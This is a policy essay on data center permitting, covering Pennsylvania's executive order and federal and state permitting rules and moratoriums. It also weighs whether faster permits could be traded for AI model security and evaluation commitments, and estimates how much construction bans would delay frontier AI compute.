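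Before August, a developer could get state permits and start moving earth before the township had voted on the zoning. *What Shapiro's New Data Center Order Does* (Meyer, 2026) quotes David Sanko, head of the state's association of township supervisors, as saying this happens with shopping malls too. Once work has begun, local officials can feel pressed to approve the rest, and Shapiro's order removes that pressure. It also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and takes all data center projects out of the state's Fast Track program, including those that accept the standards.

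The governor's announcement made the executive order sound harsher than it is. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) first says that the state will review applications only from developers who have committed to the standards and won local approval, but later describes a slower route for developers who refuse.

### Whether Shapiro betrayed abundance

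The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says he did. Its *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* calls the order "permitting hell" and accuses him of following the polls. It notes that about a month before the order, he boasted that Pennsylvania had become a national model for speed. It also argues that he missed a chance for Pennsylvania to profit from New York's moratorium, as it did a decade ago when New York banned fracking.

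R Street's evidence on the benefits comes from Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers pay nearly half of the property tax, and Quincy, Washington, where they pay about 57 percent and the town has a new $120 million high school. Pennsylvania could not simply copy Loudoun, because much of the county's money comes from a tax on computer equipment, and Pennsylvania does not tax business equipment in that way. Its townships would collect tax mainly on land and buildings, which are worth far less than the chips inside.

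R Street contrasts Shapiro with Pennsylvania's Democratic senator, John Fetterman, who said that America must lead in AI because "otherwise we live under China's rules" and called a moratorium "China First". Both remarks were about moratoriums, and Shapiro has not imposed one. Fetterman's argument would apply to the order only if its conditions stopped so much construction that they worked like a ban. Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Shapiro, told a state board that the administration did not want to say there was nowhere to build. He pointed to parts of Pennsylvania with one house per square mile, where he thought nobody would object.

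In August, public databases listed more than 100 proposed data centers in Pennsylvania. Of these, 58 had discussed permits with the state, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had everything they needed for a first phase. Most of the projects that R Street fears losing and residents are protesting may never have had a customer.

Some parts of the order fit abundance principles better than others. Making data centers pay for the power lines they need is ordinary economics, and it removes one of the main reasons neighbors oppose them. The order also directs the state to speed up permits for clean power plants and storage on old industrial land and to make it easier to install better wires on existing transmission routes. Abundance groups have wanted both measures for years, but R Street mentions neither.

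The hiring rules and community benefit agreements are harder to defend on these principles. They are a fair example of "everything-bagel liberalism," Klein's phrase for adding worthy goals to a project until it becomes slow and expensive. An abundance supporter should also dislike giving townships the first decision. Shapiro could reply that townships already controlled zoning, and that a project with local consent is less likely to end up in court.

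Shapiro faced criticism from other sides too, though the state's construction unions supported the standards. The Better Path Coalition, an environmental group, wanted a three-year moratorium. Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent for governor, blamed him for encouraging data centers, according to PhillyVoice's *Gov. Shapiro imposes restrictions on 'speculative' data centers* (2026). Her campaigning against data centers is some evidence against Yglesias's view that the issue will fade.

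### Whether abundance serves the AI industry

Critics on the left think Shapiro's original enthusiasm was the movement's true position. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that technology firms were using the abundance agenda to get public subsidies and scarce energy. It pointed out that Klein and Thompson, in the movement's founding book, want to cut the fossil fuel share of American energy from 60 percent to almost nothing, but many politicians now cite AI as a reason to burn more gas and coal.

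The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, similarly argues that liberals who call for lighter environmental review give cover to an administration that offers federal land to data centers only if they run on fossil fuels. The group also cites a Business Insider estimate that states give up $2 million in tax breaks for each permanent data center job. Its director, Jeff Hauser, has urged AI safety advocates to support a moratorium.

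The New Republic adds that the data center boom undercuts the claim that America has forgotten how to build. Companies with enough money are building quickly, and they are making housing scarcer by bidding up the price of land. Abundance writers could answer that these companies can pay almost any price to avoid delay, while a builder of cheap apartments cannot. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that data centers need the movement's help less than apartments do.

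AI companies would clearly benefit from faster permits, but critics make the stronger claim that AI money has shaped the movement's goals. Their main example is a $120 million fund for abundance and growth that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, announced in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, launched Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Half of the fund came from Patrick Collison of Stripe, according to The New Republic. Coefficient Giving presented the fund as a way to speed up economic growth and scientific progress while lowering the cost of living.

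Other donors have closer ties to the industry. John Arnold, whose foundation often pays for abundance work, sits on Meta's board and advises the company on energy for data centers. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association funded by OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others, was a sponsor of the 2025 conference.

Coefficient Giving complicates the critics' account because it has also been one of the largest funders of AI safety research since the mid-2010s. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety work. A funder that only wanted AI to grow faster would be unlikely to pay so many people to warn about it. But Coefficient Giving has also had ties to the industry. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million and received a seat on the board. Its grants are consistent with wanting plenty of construction and careful limits on the models, with little interest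 in stopping data centers.

The producer's essay in Breakthrough Journal accuses the critics of hypocrisy over funding. The American Prospect put philanthropy for abundance in the tens of millions of dollars a year. According to the essay, the democracy movement receives about $3 billion, the women's movement $7 billion and the climate movement $9 billion, also largely from billionaires. The producer concedes that the abundance movement is often "aligned with the interests of capital" but declines to apologize for it.

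This answers the charge that the abundance movement is unusually well funded, but a small movement can depend more on a few donors than a large one does. That dependence could also grow. The essay cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could create as much as $100 billion in new charitable money, much of it held by people inclined to support abundance. If so, many of the movement's donors would have fortunes tied to the value of AI companies.

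None of this proves that donors dictate opinions. The New Republic acknowledges that The Argument, a magazine that has received money from Arnold, Collison and Open Philanthropy, has published several articles criticizing the AI boom. A better test of donors' influence is whether groups in the movement will support a limit on AI that goes against the industry's interests. The Institute for Progress came close with the research thresholds that Fist and Khan proposed, though their plan would pay companies to change course rather than force them to.

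## Whether faster permits can be exchanged for security and safety commitments

The federal government could also offer AI companies faster permits in return for security and safety commitments, as the Institute for Progress proposes for its Special Compute Zones. If the exchange worked, people who want data centers and people who fear what companies train in them could support the same permits. President Biden ordered a version of it in January 2025, but President Trump revoked the order 190 days later, too soon to learn whether it worked.

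### How a conditional permit works

In a conditional permit, the government offers something that a company can't easily get elsewhere, such as land, a quick review or a loan. The company accepts duties in return, an agency checks that the company meets them, and the permit or lease sets the penalty for failure. Ordinary permits already work this way. An air permit limits what a gas turbine may emit, instruments measure the exhaust, and the state can fine the owner if emissions exceed the limit. Conditions about AI are harder to check, because no instrument shows whether a spy could copy a model or whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

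Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on their land for frontier AI data centers. The departments would choose the companies by June 30, 2025, and agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of that year. The companies would aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

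The order listed ten terms for the leases, four of which concerned security or the models themselves. A company would have to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The AI Safety Institute, then a small federal testing body, would help choose the standards. The company would also sign an agreement with the institute to allow research and evaluations on any model it developed, ran or stored at the site.

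The evaluation term went further than Special Compute Zones, whose conditions cover only theft and sabotage. But it required companies only to cooperate with tests, not to pass them. If an evaluation showed that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the ten terms would not stop the company from releasing the model or training a stronger one.

The order was also vague about what would happen if a company broke the terms. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and the Energy Department would impose much the same rules where the law allowed. For the other terms, the government would presumably have relied on its powers as landlord, such as ending the lease. A government that wanted American leadership in AI would be reluctant to do that to a tenant with billions of dollars in chips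 on the site. The terms also applied only to federal sites, so a company could train a model at a private data center without accepting any of them.

### What survived the change of president

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order. The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power lines, gas turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

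The July order offers companies more than Biden's did. It directs the Commerce Department to launch financial support for qualifying projects and agencies to look for ways to exempt them from detailed environmental review. If federal money pays for less than half of a project, agencies are to presume that the money alone does not trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency is also to help speed up permits on private land. The two orders differ most in what they ask of companies.

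| Condition | January 2025 order (14141) | July 2025 order (14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and computers | Companies follow federal security standards | No general duty; military leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
| Testing models | Companies sign a research and evaluation agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Companies report them and limit the role of any that the departments reject on security grounds | None |
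| Government use of models | Companies offer access on market terms or better | None |
| Electricity | Companies obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour | None; gas, coal and nuclear equipment can qualify for federal help |
| Costs | Companies pay all of them, including environmental reviews | The government may offer loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Penalties | The Defense Department writes them within a year | None |

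The July order kept none of the January order's security or evaluation duties as general rules. It mentions national security mainly as a reason to help a company, since a data center can qualify for support if it "protects national security". The order's "force protection" language on military leases lets the Defense Department ask for more, but that term means guarding troops and bases, and the order does not mention model weights.

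Although the revocation cancelled the instruction, the departments can still put security terms in their own leases. The Energy Department asked companies in April 2025 how they would build AI infrastructure on its land, and it made a further announcement about its sites alongside the July order, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). It chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department knows how to guard secrets at such places, some of which have handled nuclear weapons material. But any duty to protect or test AI models there now has to come from individual leases, so it may differ from site to site.

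Trump released his AI Action Plan on the same day as the July order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). One of its headings calls for faster permits "while Guaranteeing Security", but "security" has a different meaning here than in the January order. Here it means keeping adversaries from inserting harmful components into American infrastructure and building AI on American hardware and software, as MeriTalk reported. Those measures might keep a Chinese-made switch out of a substation but would do little to stop an employee from copying a model's weights. The plan also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models, but it does not make this a condition of getting land or permits.

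Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, nonetheless called the plan "a coherent and comprehensive roadmap" for American leadership in safe AI, according to TechTarget. He praised its support for American chipmaking and its enforcement of export controls, which a safety advocate might reasonably value more than the terms of a few leases.

The Institute for Progress had asked Trump to replace Biden's order with one that fixed three faults. In its view, Biden's order had no full plan for speeding up permits or dealing with equipment shortages, it allowed only clean power, and its security rules were too weak to prevent the theft of the most important models. The July order sped up permits and supported gas power, but it removed the security rules that the Institute had wanted strengthened.

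The security rules may have been dropped partly because they were bundled with other requirements. The same leases asked for new clean power, American-made chips and computing time for small firms, and the departments were also to weigh each applicant's labor standards. An administration that disliked the climate and labor terms could throw out the whole order, including the security terms. A shorter list might have had a better chance of surviving, though Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in his first week.

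### The permitting act of 2026

The two orders mostly affected what federal agencies do with their own land, money and staff, while the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) changed the permitting laws. Two Republican and two Democratic senators unveiled it as S. 5653 on September 30, 2026, according to Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33, and the House followed by 249 to 176, as Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reported. Trump signed it on December 3. The signed version had a House number, H.R. 2347, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

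The act keeps the existing one-year and two-year limits on environmental reviews. Agencies then generally have 90 or 120 days to decide on the remaining permits, according to Sheppard's law firm summary, *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). Opponents generally have 150 days to sue. If a court finds an environmental review defective, the court will normally send it back for correction while the permit stays in force and construction continues. The act also exempts many upgrades to existing power lines from review and gives federal regulators more power to approve lines between states.

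Opponents of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line twice persuaded judges to stop work on it. Under the new act, a flawed environmental review would not normally be enough to halt construction. But courts can still issue preliminary orders under other federal laws, including the refuge law that the opponents also relied on.

The act's main conditions on data centers concern electricity. A utility that serves a data center of 20 megawatts or more may not pass the extra cost on to other customers, even if the data center later closes, and must get money or financial guarantees before it builds the equipment. The consulting firm Grid Strategies expects data centers to pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old rules. Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped write the act, cited this estimate in a statement reported in Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs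 “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). The law firms' summaries list no duty to protect model weights or let anyone test a model.

Major AI companies avoided public statements about the act. According to Mother Jones, the Institute for Progress worked to pass it and called it the most ambitious effort of its kind in modern American history. The Institute had good reasons unrelated to AI, since the act also helps solar farms and power lines. But the Institute had proposed offering faster permits in exchange for security commitments, and it has now helped to speed up permits considerably without getting any such commitments.

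Mother Jones and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* mention unions, energy companies, environmental groups and tribes in the fight over the act, but no AI safety group on either side. Some AI safety groups may have taken a position that the press did not cover. Environmental opponents objected to the data centers, and Senator Ed Markey called the act a "greased-up slip n' slide" for approving them.

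The act could make later conditions harder to impose. As introduced, it generally barred federal agencies from revoking, suspending or altering permits already in effect, according to the National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). An agency invoking an exception would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. If the agency lost, the developer could recover its permit, its costs and a further 25 to 50 percent of what it had spent on the project.

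The signed act still protects approved projects, with exceptions that include fraud, certain urgent harms and material breaches of a permit's terms, according to Sheppard. A security duty written into a permit at the start would therefore remain enforceable. A duty added by a later president would need another exception. The act has a broad exception for actions taken under "any applicable law or regulation", so Congress could probably still impose security rules on existing sites by passing a new law. An official who merely changed her mind about a permit would have much less power to alter it. The introduced version of the bill also let agencies change a permit at the developer's request, which would make it easier to loosen a permit's conditions than to tighten them.

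This matters most for permits that agencies issue soon. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, told the Mountain West News Bureau that the act gives the Trump administration two years to push through permits on federal land, including for data centers. If those permits contain no AI conditions, the next administration will inherit them that way.

### Companies that can build without federal help

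Most data centers need little from Washington. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), whether one gets built depends first on community support and then on state and local zoning and permits. A company could ignore all ten of Biden's lease terms by building on private land in Texas. On a federal site, it would have had to accept them and then wait about 30 months from selection to full operation under the order's schedule. Anthropic estimates that building a frontier training site takes 18 to 24 months once the approvals are in place. The federal offer therefore made sense mainly for a company that could not get land, power and zoning elsewhere.

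Supporters can reply that local moratoriums and New York's order have put more companies in that position, and that federal land avoids most local zoning. Leaving a 5-gigawatt cluster idle for three months would waste about $20 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of security.

The reply is a good one for the few largest training sites, which worry safety advocates most, but a poor one for the many smaller data centers that run finished models.

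General permitting reform weakens the argument that faster permits can be exchanged for security and safety commitments. A company will accept conditions for faster approval only if the ordinary process is slow, and the 2026 act speeds up federal approvals for everyone. Supporters of the exchange should therefore prefer reforms that exclude large AI data centers, so that the government can still offer those projects faster permits. Few abundance groups have asked for such an exclusion.

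Besides permits, the government could attach security terms to the loans and grants in the July order, or to priority orders for gas turbines under the Defense Production Act. State governments could make similar offers, but Pennsylvania's conditions concern power, water, jobs and local consent. The 2026 act, as it stood in November, let states award scarce grid service by competition, based on the benefit to other electricity customers. A state could not easily use that test to reward a company for securing its models.

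### Approval comes before the evidence

A government grants permits before construction, but it can judge a company's security only once the company has something to protect. Under Biden's timetable, applicants would have submitted security plans in the spring of 2025, and agencies would have tried to finish the permits by December, a month before the Defense Department's rules on protecting hardware were due. No model would have been trained at full capacity before 2028. By then the company would have had its land, permits and power, so the government would have had little left to withhold.

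One remedy is to give the benefits in stages. The Institute for Progress already wants the Energy Department to release loans in steps, and each step could depend on a security test. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed an audit. The 2026 act similarly makes data centers put up money before a utility builds for them.

A stricter remedy is a second permit to operate, which nuclear regulators traditionally required after the permit to build. It gives the government power at the right moment, just before operation begins, but it also frightens investors. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham reactor in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion and never ran it commercially, after Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Abundance supporters want to eliminate this kind of risk. As a compromise, the government could write the security tests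 before construction starts, so that a company knows what it has to pass and nobody can add a new objection at the end. Setting tests in advance works better for locks, networks and staff screening than for the dangers of a model that does not exist yet.

The checks also require qualified people. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to help private companies with security, so the same agencies might both help design a company's defenses and judge whether they were good enough. Separate teams could do the two jobs. Biden's order partly allowed for this by assigning the evaluation of models to the AI Safety Institute.

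### Terms that change with the president

Biden's order lasted about a quarter of the time it takes to build a large data center. A company that spends heavily to meet one president's security terms risks the next president dropping them and letting its rivals build without them. Safety advocates also take a risk, because they would permanently give up their opposition to a project in return for conditions that might last six months.

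Supporters reply that a signed lease is a contract, so revoking an order would not by itself erase security terms that a company had already accepted. This would help protect the terms under a new president who was indifferent to them, but less so under one who wanted them gone, because the government can usually waive duties that a tenant owes it.

The other reply is that Congress should write the terms into law. The 2026 act is an early test of how well that works. Many Democrats who supported it wanted wind and solar projects to get permits, but Trump said in November that he would not approve wind turbines even if it passed, according to Mother Jones. For such situations, the act provides a remedy, including damages in some cases, to developers who can prove that the government deliberately discriminates against one kind of energy. If wind developers win these cases, people who want AI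 conditions will have some evidence that a legislated bargain can bind a president who dislikes it. But wind developers have money at stake and can sue, while nobody has a similar financial reason to sue if an agency stops checking whether an AI company guards its models.

The rules on electricity costs are better evidence for supporters of the exchange. In March 2026, seven AI and cloud companies accepted a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. The pledge was not legally binding and had no penalties, according to Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power*. Nine months later, Congress passed an act that required data centers to pay and also sped up permits. Congress can therefore pass a law that exchanges faster permits for conditions, at least when voters see the problem on their monthly bills.

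Security terms have no such constituency, and the December vote may have been the best chance to get them. Some Democrats wanted to wait and negotiate a better deal in January, when their party takes control of both chambers. The new Congress can still attach terms to loans, land and scarce equipment, but companies no longer need its help to get shorter reviews.

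## How much blocked construction slows frontier AI

Faster permits are worth bargaining over, and moratoriums slow AI, only if waiting to build holds AI companies back. No American state had stopped data center construction before 2026, so there was little evidence on whether it does. Several governors have now tried or promised to stop it, and firms that track construction have estimated how much the pauses delay.

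### What officials have halted

In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings. Construction of that project is now on indefinite hold, according to The A.V. Club's *New York passes a one-year moratorium on AI data centers*. New York ordered its moratorium in July. Legislators there had first proposed a three-year pause but cut it to one year before passing their own bill, according to Garofalo and Adelson in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*.

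Texas matters far more to the AI industry. It has 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, about 23 percent of the national total, according to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, written for the tracking firm Cleanview. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new data center connections until the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its utility regulator had audited the requests. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and other permits for the same projects. The environmental regulator resumed normal review in mid-November, weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX.

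The Texas freeze had gaps even while it lasted. Kern cites a report by the advocacy groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that within days of Abbott's September letter, the regulator mailed preliminary approvals for three gas power projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on January 19 and has promised a new pause until the legislature passes protections for residents.

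Oregon and New Mexico have moved the same way. Oregon's governor asked her environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium. In New Mexico, colleagues told the legislators who proposed a statewide pause in July that it was "dead on arrival". By December, Governor-elect Deb Haaland had pledged to order one on her first day, and lawmakers were considering an 18-month pause, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, suspects that some of the new supporters, who helped bring Oracle and OpenAI's 1,400-acre Project Jupiter campus to the state, will weaken the rules that follow the pause.

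Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause by the day after the November election. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 percent of the American total. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states, including some where the candidate was only leading. Several of these governors will need support from legislators, and Republicans kept both chambers in Ohio and the state Senate in Texas. Thomas also points out that the winners promised pauses until new rules exist, not bans.

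Most local bans are temporary too. The hundred or so in place by the summer were mostly in Michigan, Ohio, Indiana and parts of the Southeast, according to Garofalo and Adelson. Denton, Texas, added a 90-day ban in December. In Monterey Park, California, however, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says a court would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use, so most local governments impose temporary bans and write stricter rules.

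### Why the counts differ so much

Estimates of the capacity that politics has put in doubt range from 3 to 191 gigawatts. The energy analytics firm Orennia gave the highest figure after the midterms, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). In August, the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost developers up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives the lowest figure, estimating that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts.

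Much of the gap comes from what each firm counts. Orennia's figure covers planned capacity, and developers plan far more than they build. Rystad weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply, and gives speculative ones little or no weight. It expects 121 gigawatts to open between 2027 and 2030, out of the 300 that companies have announced for those years.

The weighting is reasonable because blocking a project that exists only in a grid queue does not slow AI. In Texas, ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts from large users, more than five times its record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here," according to Kern. A 2025 state law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and prove that they control a site.

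Counts of individual projects have a similar problem. Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. The research firm Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations when Axios reported on its database earlier in the year. Opponents have since won more cancellations. Quality Technology Services gave up a 2,100-acre campus near a Virginia battlefield in July after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global.

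Live in the Future, a website, reported that Bernstein Research classified 38 gigawatts of data center projects as "stranded" by opposition, and called this 2.5 times the capacity of all operating American data centers. That comparison assumes 15 gigawatts in operation, but Cleanview counts 65, which would make the stranded projects equal to a little over half of operating capacity. Even that comparison is generous, because the stranded projects would exist only on paper.

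Counting new buildings is a better check. Cleanview's analysts look at satellite images every month and record when foundations and steel appear, ignoring land clearing. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of data centers from July through September, down 28 percent from a record 11.7 in the spring, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. A 450-megawatt building for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, was among the largest started that month, even though the state's permit freeze was in effect.

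The Texas and New York pauses are unlikely to explain the weak summer, because a building that went up in August would normally have had its approvals already. The pauses could affect the figures for 2027 and later. Nationwide, 58 gigawatts of data center capacity are under construction, nearly as much as is in operation.

### Law, equipment, power and money

Some of the delay that people blame on permits would happen anyway. Suppose a data center needs a state permit that takes 12 months and a transformer that takes 24. If the developer orders the transformer on the first day, a pause that adds a year to the permit doesn't delay the project, because both arrive after 24 months. If the lender refuses to pay for the transformer until the permit is issued, the same pause delays the project by a full year. The effect of a legal delay therefore depends on what the developer can do while waiting.

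Projects were running late before any state had a moratorium. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were delayed, according to Axios. Local opposition may account for some of those delays. Rystad tries to separate the causes of future delays. It estimates that slow construction will push nearly a third of the roughly 72 gigawatts it expects in 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. That is more than 20 gigawatts, compared with the 3 gigawatts it attributes to a new Texas pause.

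Rystad also finds that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Only 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval, so a moratorium on new permits would not apply to the rest.

Sources disagree about which physical shortage is the worst. The International Energy Agency points to the grid in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, large data centers and renewable power plants can each take one to five years to build, while transmission works can take three to five times longer. The article also describes shortages of turbine blades, which affect companies trying to avoid the grid by burning gas on site.

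Chips may be the tighter limit in Texas. Modo Energy, a research firm, counts about 25 gigawatts under construction there, 4.6 with permits and 90 that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. Brandt Vermillion, its head of US research, said in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, getting enough chips should be the bigger worry for the future of Texas data centers. He thought the outlook would change "a ton" if she also went after projects under construction.

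*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 essay from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years. It expected the 1.2-gigawatt campus that Crusoe is building in Abilene to take two years from the start of construction, and Meta's larger Hyperion site to take four or five. Lead times lengthen as projects grow, so compute growth could slow even if county boards approved every application.

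This evidence suggests that equipment, grid connections and construction hold back most of the data centers due before about 2029. Approvals matter more for later ones, because nearly all of those still need them. The effect of blocking a site also depends on which input is scarcest. If chips are scarcest, the blocked site's chips go to another building, provided that it has power, but if powered buildings are scarcest, chips sit unused in warehouses and each blocked site reduces the computing power available.

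Laws can also slow construction by raising its cost. After the election, shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell almost 19 percent and shares in Oracle fell 9 percent, according to Zeitlin. Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise capital. Rystad expects payment rules to outlast the construction pauses. From January, Virginia will require new data center customers to sign 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. A well-funded AI company can afford that for a campus it needs, so the rule mostly keeps out speculators.

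### A formula for the delay

A simple calculation shows how much a regional ban could delay compute at most. Suppose that AI compute doubles every year, so that companies add as much in a year as they had at the start. A region with a share *s* of the new capacity closes for one year, and a fraction *r* of its blocked projects opens elsewhere on time. Companies then lose s(1 − r) of the year's additions. Additions make up half of the total they would have had at the end of the year, so the total falls short by s(1 − r)/2. Compute doubles in a year, so the time it takes to make up the shortfall, in years, is:

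delay = −log₂(1 − s(1 − r)/2)

For example, if a region with 5 percent of new capacity closes to construction and 80 percent of the blocked projects move elsewhere, companies lose 1 percent of the additions and 0.5 percent of total capacity. The delay is about 2.6 days.

| Region closed for a year | Share of new capacity | Delay if 80% relocates | Delay if nothing relocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3% | 1.6 days | 8 days |
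| A mid-sized state | 5% | 2.6 days | 13 days |
| Texas | 23% | 12 days | 64 days |
| Cleanview's nine states | 41% | 22 days | 4 months |
| Three-quarters of all new capacity | 75% | 41 days | 8 months |

The Texas and nine-state shares come from Cleanview's count of planned American capacity. New York's share is the nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in its grid queue divided by Cleanview's national total, which works out to about 387 gigawatts. These are shares of American plans, so they overstate the effect on the world's compute.

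For small shares, the delay is about 0.7 years times the share actually lost. The doubling rate makes little difference. If compute tripled every year instead, the 2.6-day delay would become 2.2 days, and the 8-month delay would become about seven and a half months.

The length of the closure matters much more. If the region with 75 percent of new capacity stays closed for a second year, and the rest of the industry adds only what it would have added anyway, compute reaches 1.75 times its starting level instead of four times. The delay is then about 14 months.

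The relocation rate is the weakest number in the table because nobody has measured it. Masley thinks it is high. He writes that other counties usually compete for a data center that one county rejects, and that big AI companies mostly go elsewhere instead of fighting. Companies have good reason to move quickly, since a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*. The large surplus of announced projects also makes relocation easier, because many developers already have a second site in mind.

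Moving projects to another state gets harder as more states restrict data centers. Noahpinion argued in August that bans in a few states would not affect AI, since a data center in Texas works as well as one in New York, but noted that Texas had by then paused data centers too. Rystad finds that states with no statewide pause and no change of regulator, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, still hold about half of the expected capacity that has not started construction. If companies crowded into those four, the extra demand would strain their grids and probably produce more local opposition. Some projects would go abroad instead, which would slow the growth of computing capacity in the United States but not necessarily AI.

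Rystad's forecast offers a rough check on the formula. In its longer scenario, the pauses last an extra year and more than 10 gigawatts are delayed. The country would then have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or 4 percent less. If AI compute were also 4 percent lower and still doubled every year, it would be about three weeks behind. That is between the formula's estimates of 12 and 64 days for closing Texas. Both methods assume yearly doubling, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

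The formula overstates the early loss because it counts a closed region's additions for the whole year as lost at once, when buildings already under construction would continue to open. The shortfall would come a year or two after the ban and would at first be smaller. The formula also understates the loss by leaving out any delay in reopening after the year ends. Rystad allows two months for approvals to resume after a pause, and its 3-gigawatt estimate grows to about 7 if agencies take six to eight months.

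### Narayanan's five to ten hours

The smallest published estimate comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Masley reports that Narayanan expects a state's one-year ban to delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers is built elsewhere. Masley doesn't include the calculation, but the formula shows which assumptions would produce this estimate.

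If none of the blocked construction moved elsewhere, a delay of 5 to 10 hours would mean that the ban removes only 0.08 to 0.16 percent of a year's new capacity. An average state would have 2 percent of the national total, and losing all of it would delay compute by about five days. Narayanan must therefore have assumed a much smaller share or discounted the effect in some other way.

One plausible set of assumptions produces Narayanan's range. Suppose the state has 2 percent of new capacity and only 16 percent of that still needs approval, the national figure from Rystad. The ban then removes 0.32 percent of the year's additions, which delays compute by about 20 hours. If this delays AI's abilities by only a half or a quarter as long, they arrive 10 or 5 hours late. Other combinations would also work, so this shows that the estimate is reasonable for an average state, but not how Narayanan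 calculated it.

The estimate does not carry over to large states or long bans. Texas has more than ten times the average share, so the same discounts give a delay of about two to five days there. The 16 percent figure also applies only for a short time, because a ban of three or four years would outlast the stock of projects that already have permits. By then, almost everything the state might have built would be waiting for approval.

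### Why capability slips less than compute

AI models improve through better methods as well as more compute, so a company that falls behind on chips falls behind by less in ability. Suppose that each year a company's compute doubles and better methods triple what it gets from each calculation. Its effective compute then grows sixfold each year. A national closure that costs it 37.5 percent of its compute would set it back 8 months if only compute were growing, but about 3 months at sixfold growth. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* predicted a delay close to this, a few months, from a full year's freeze.

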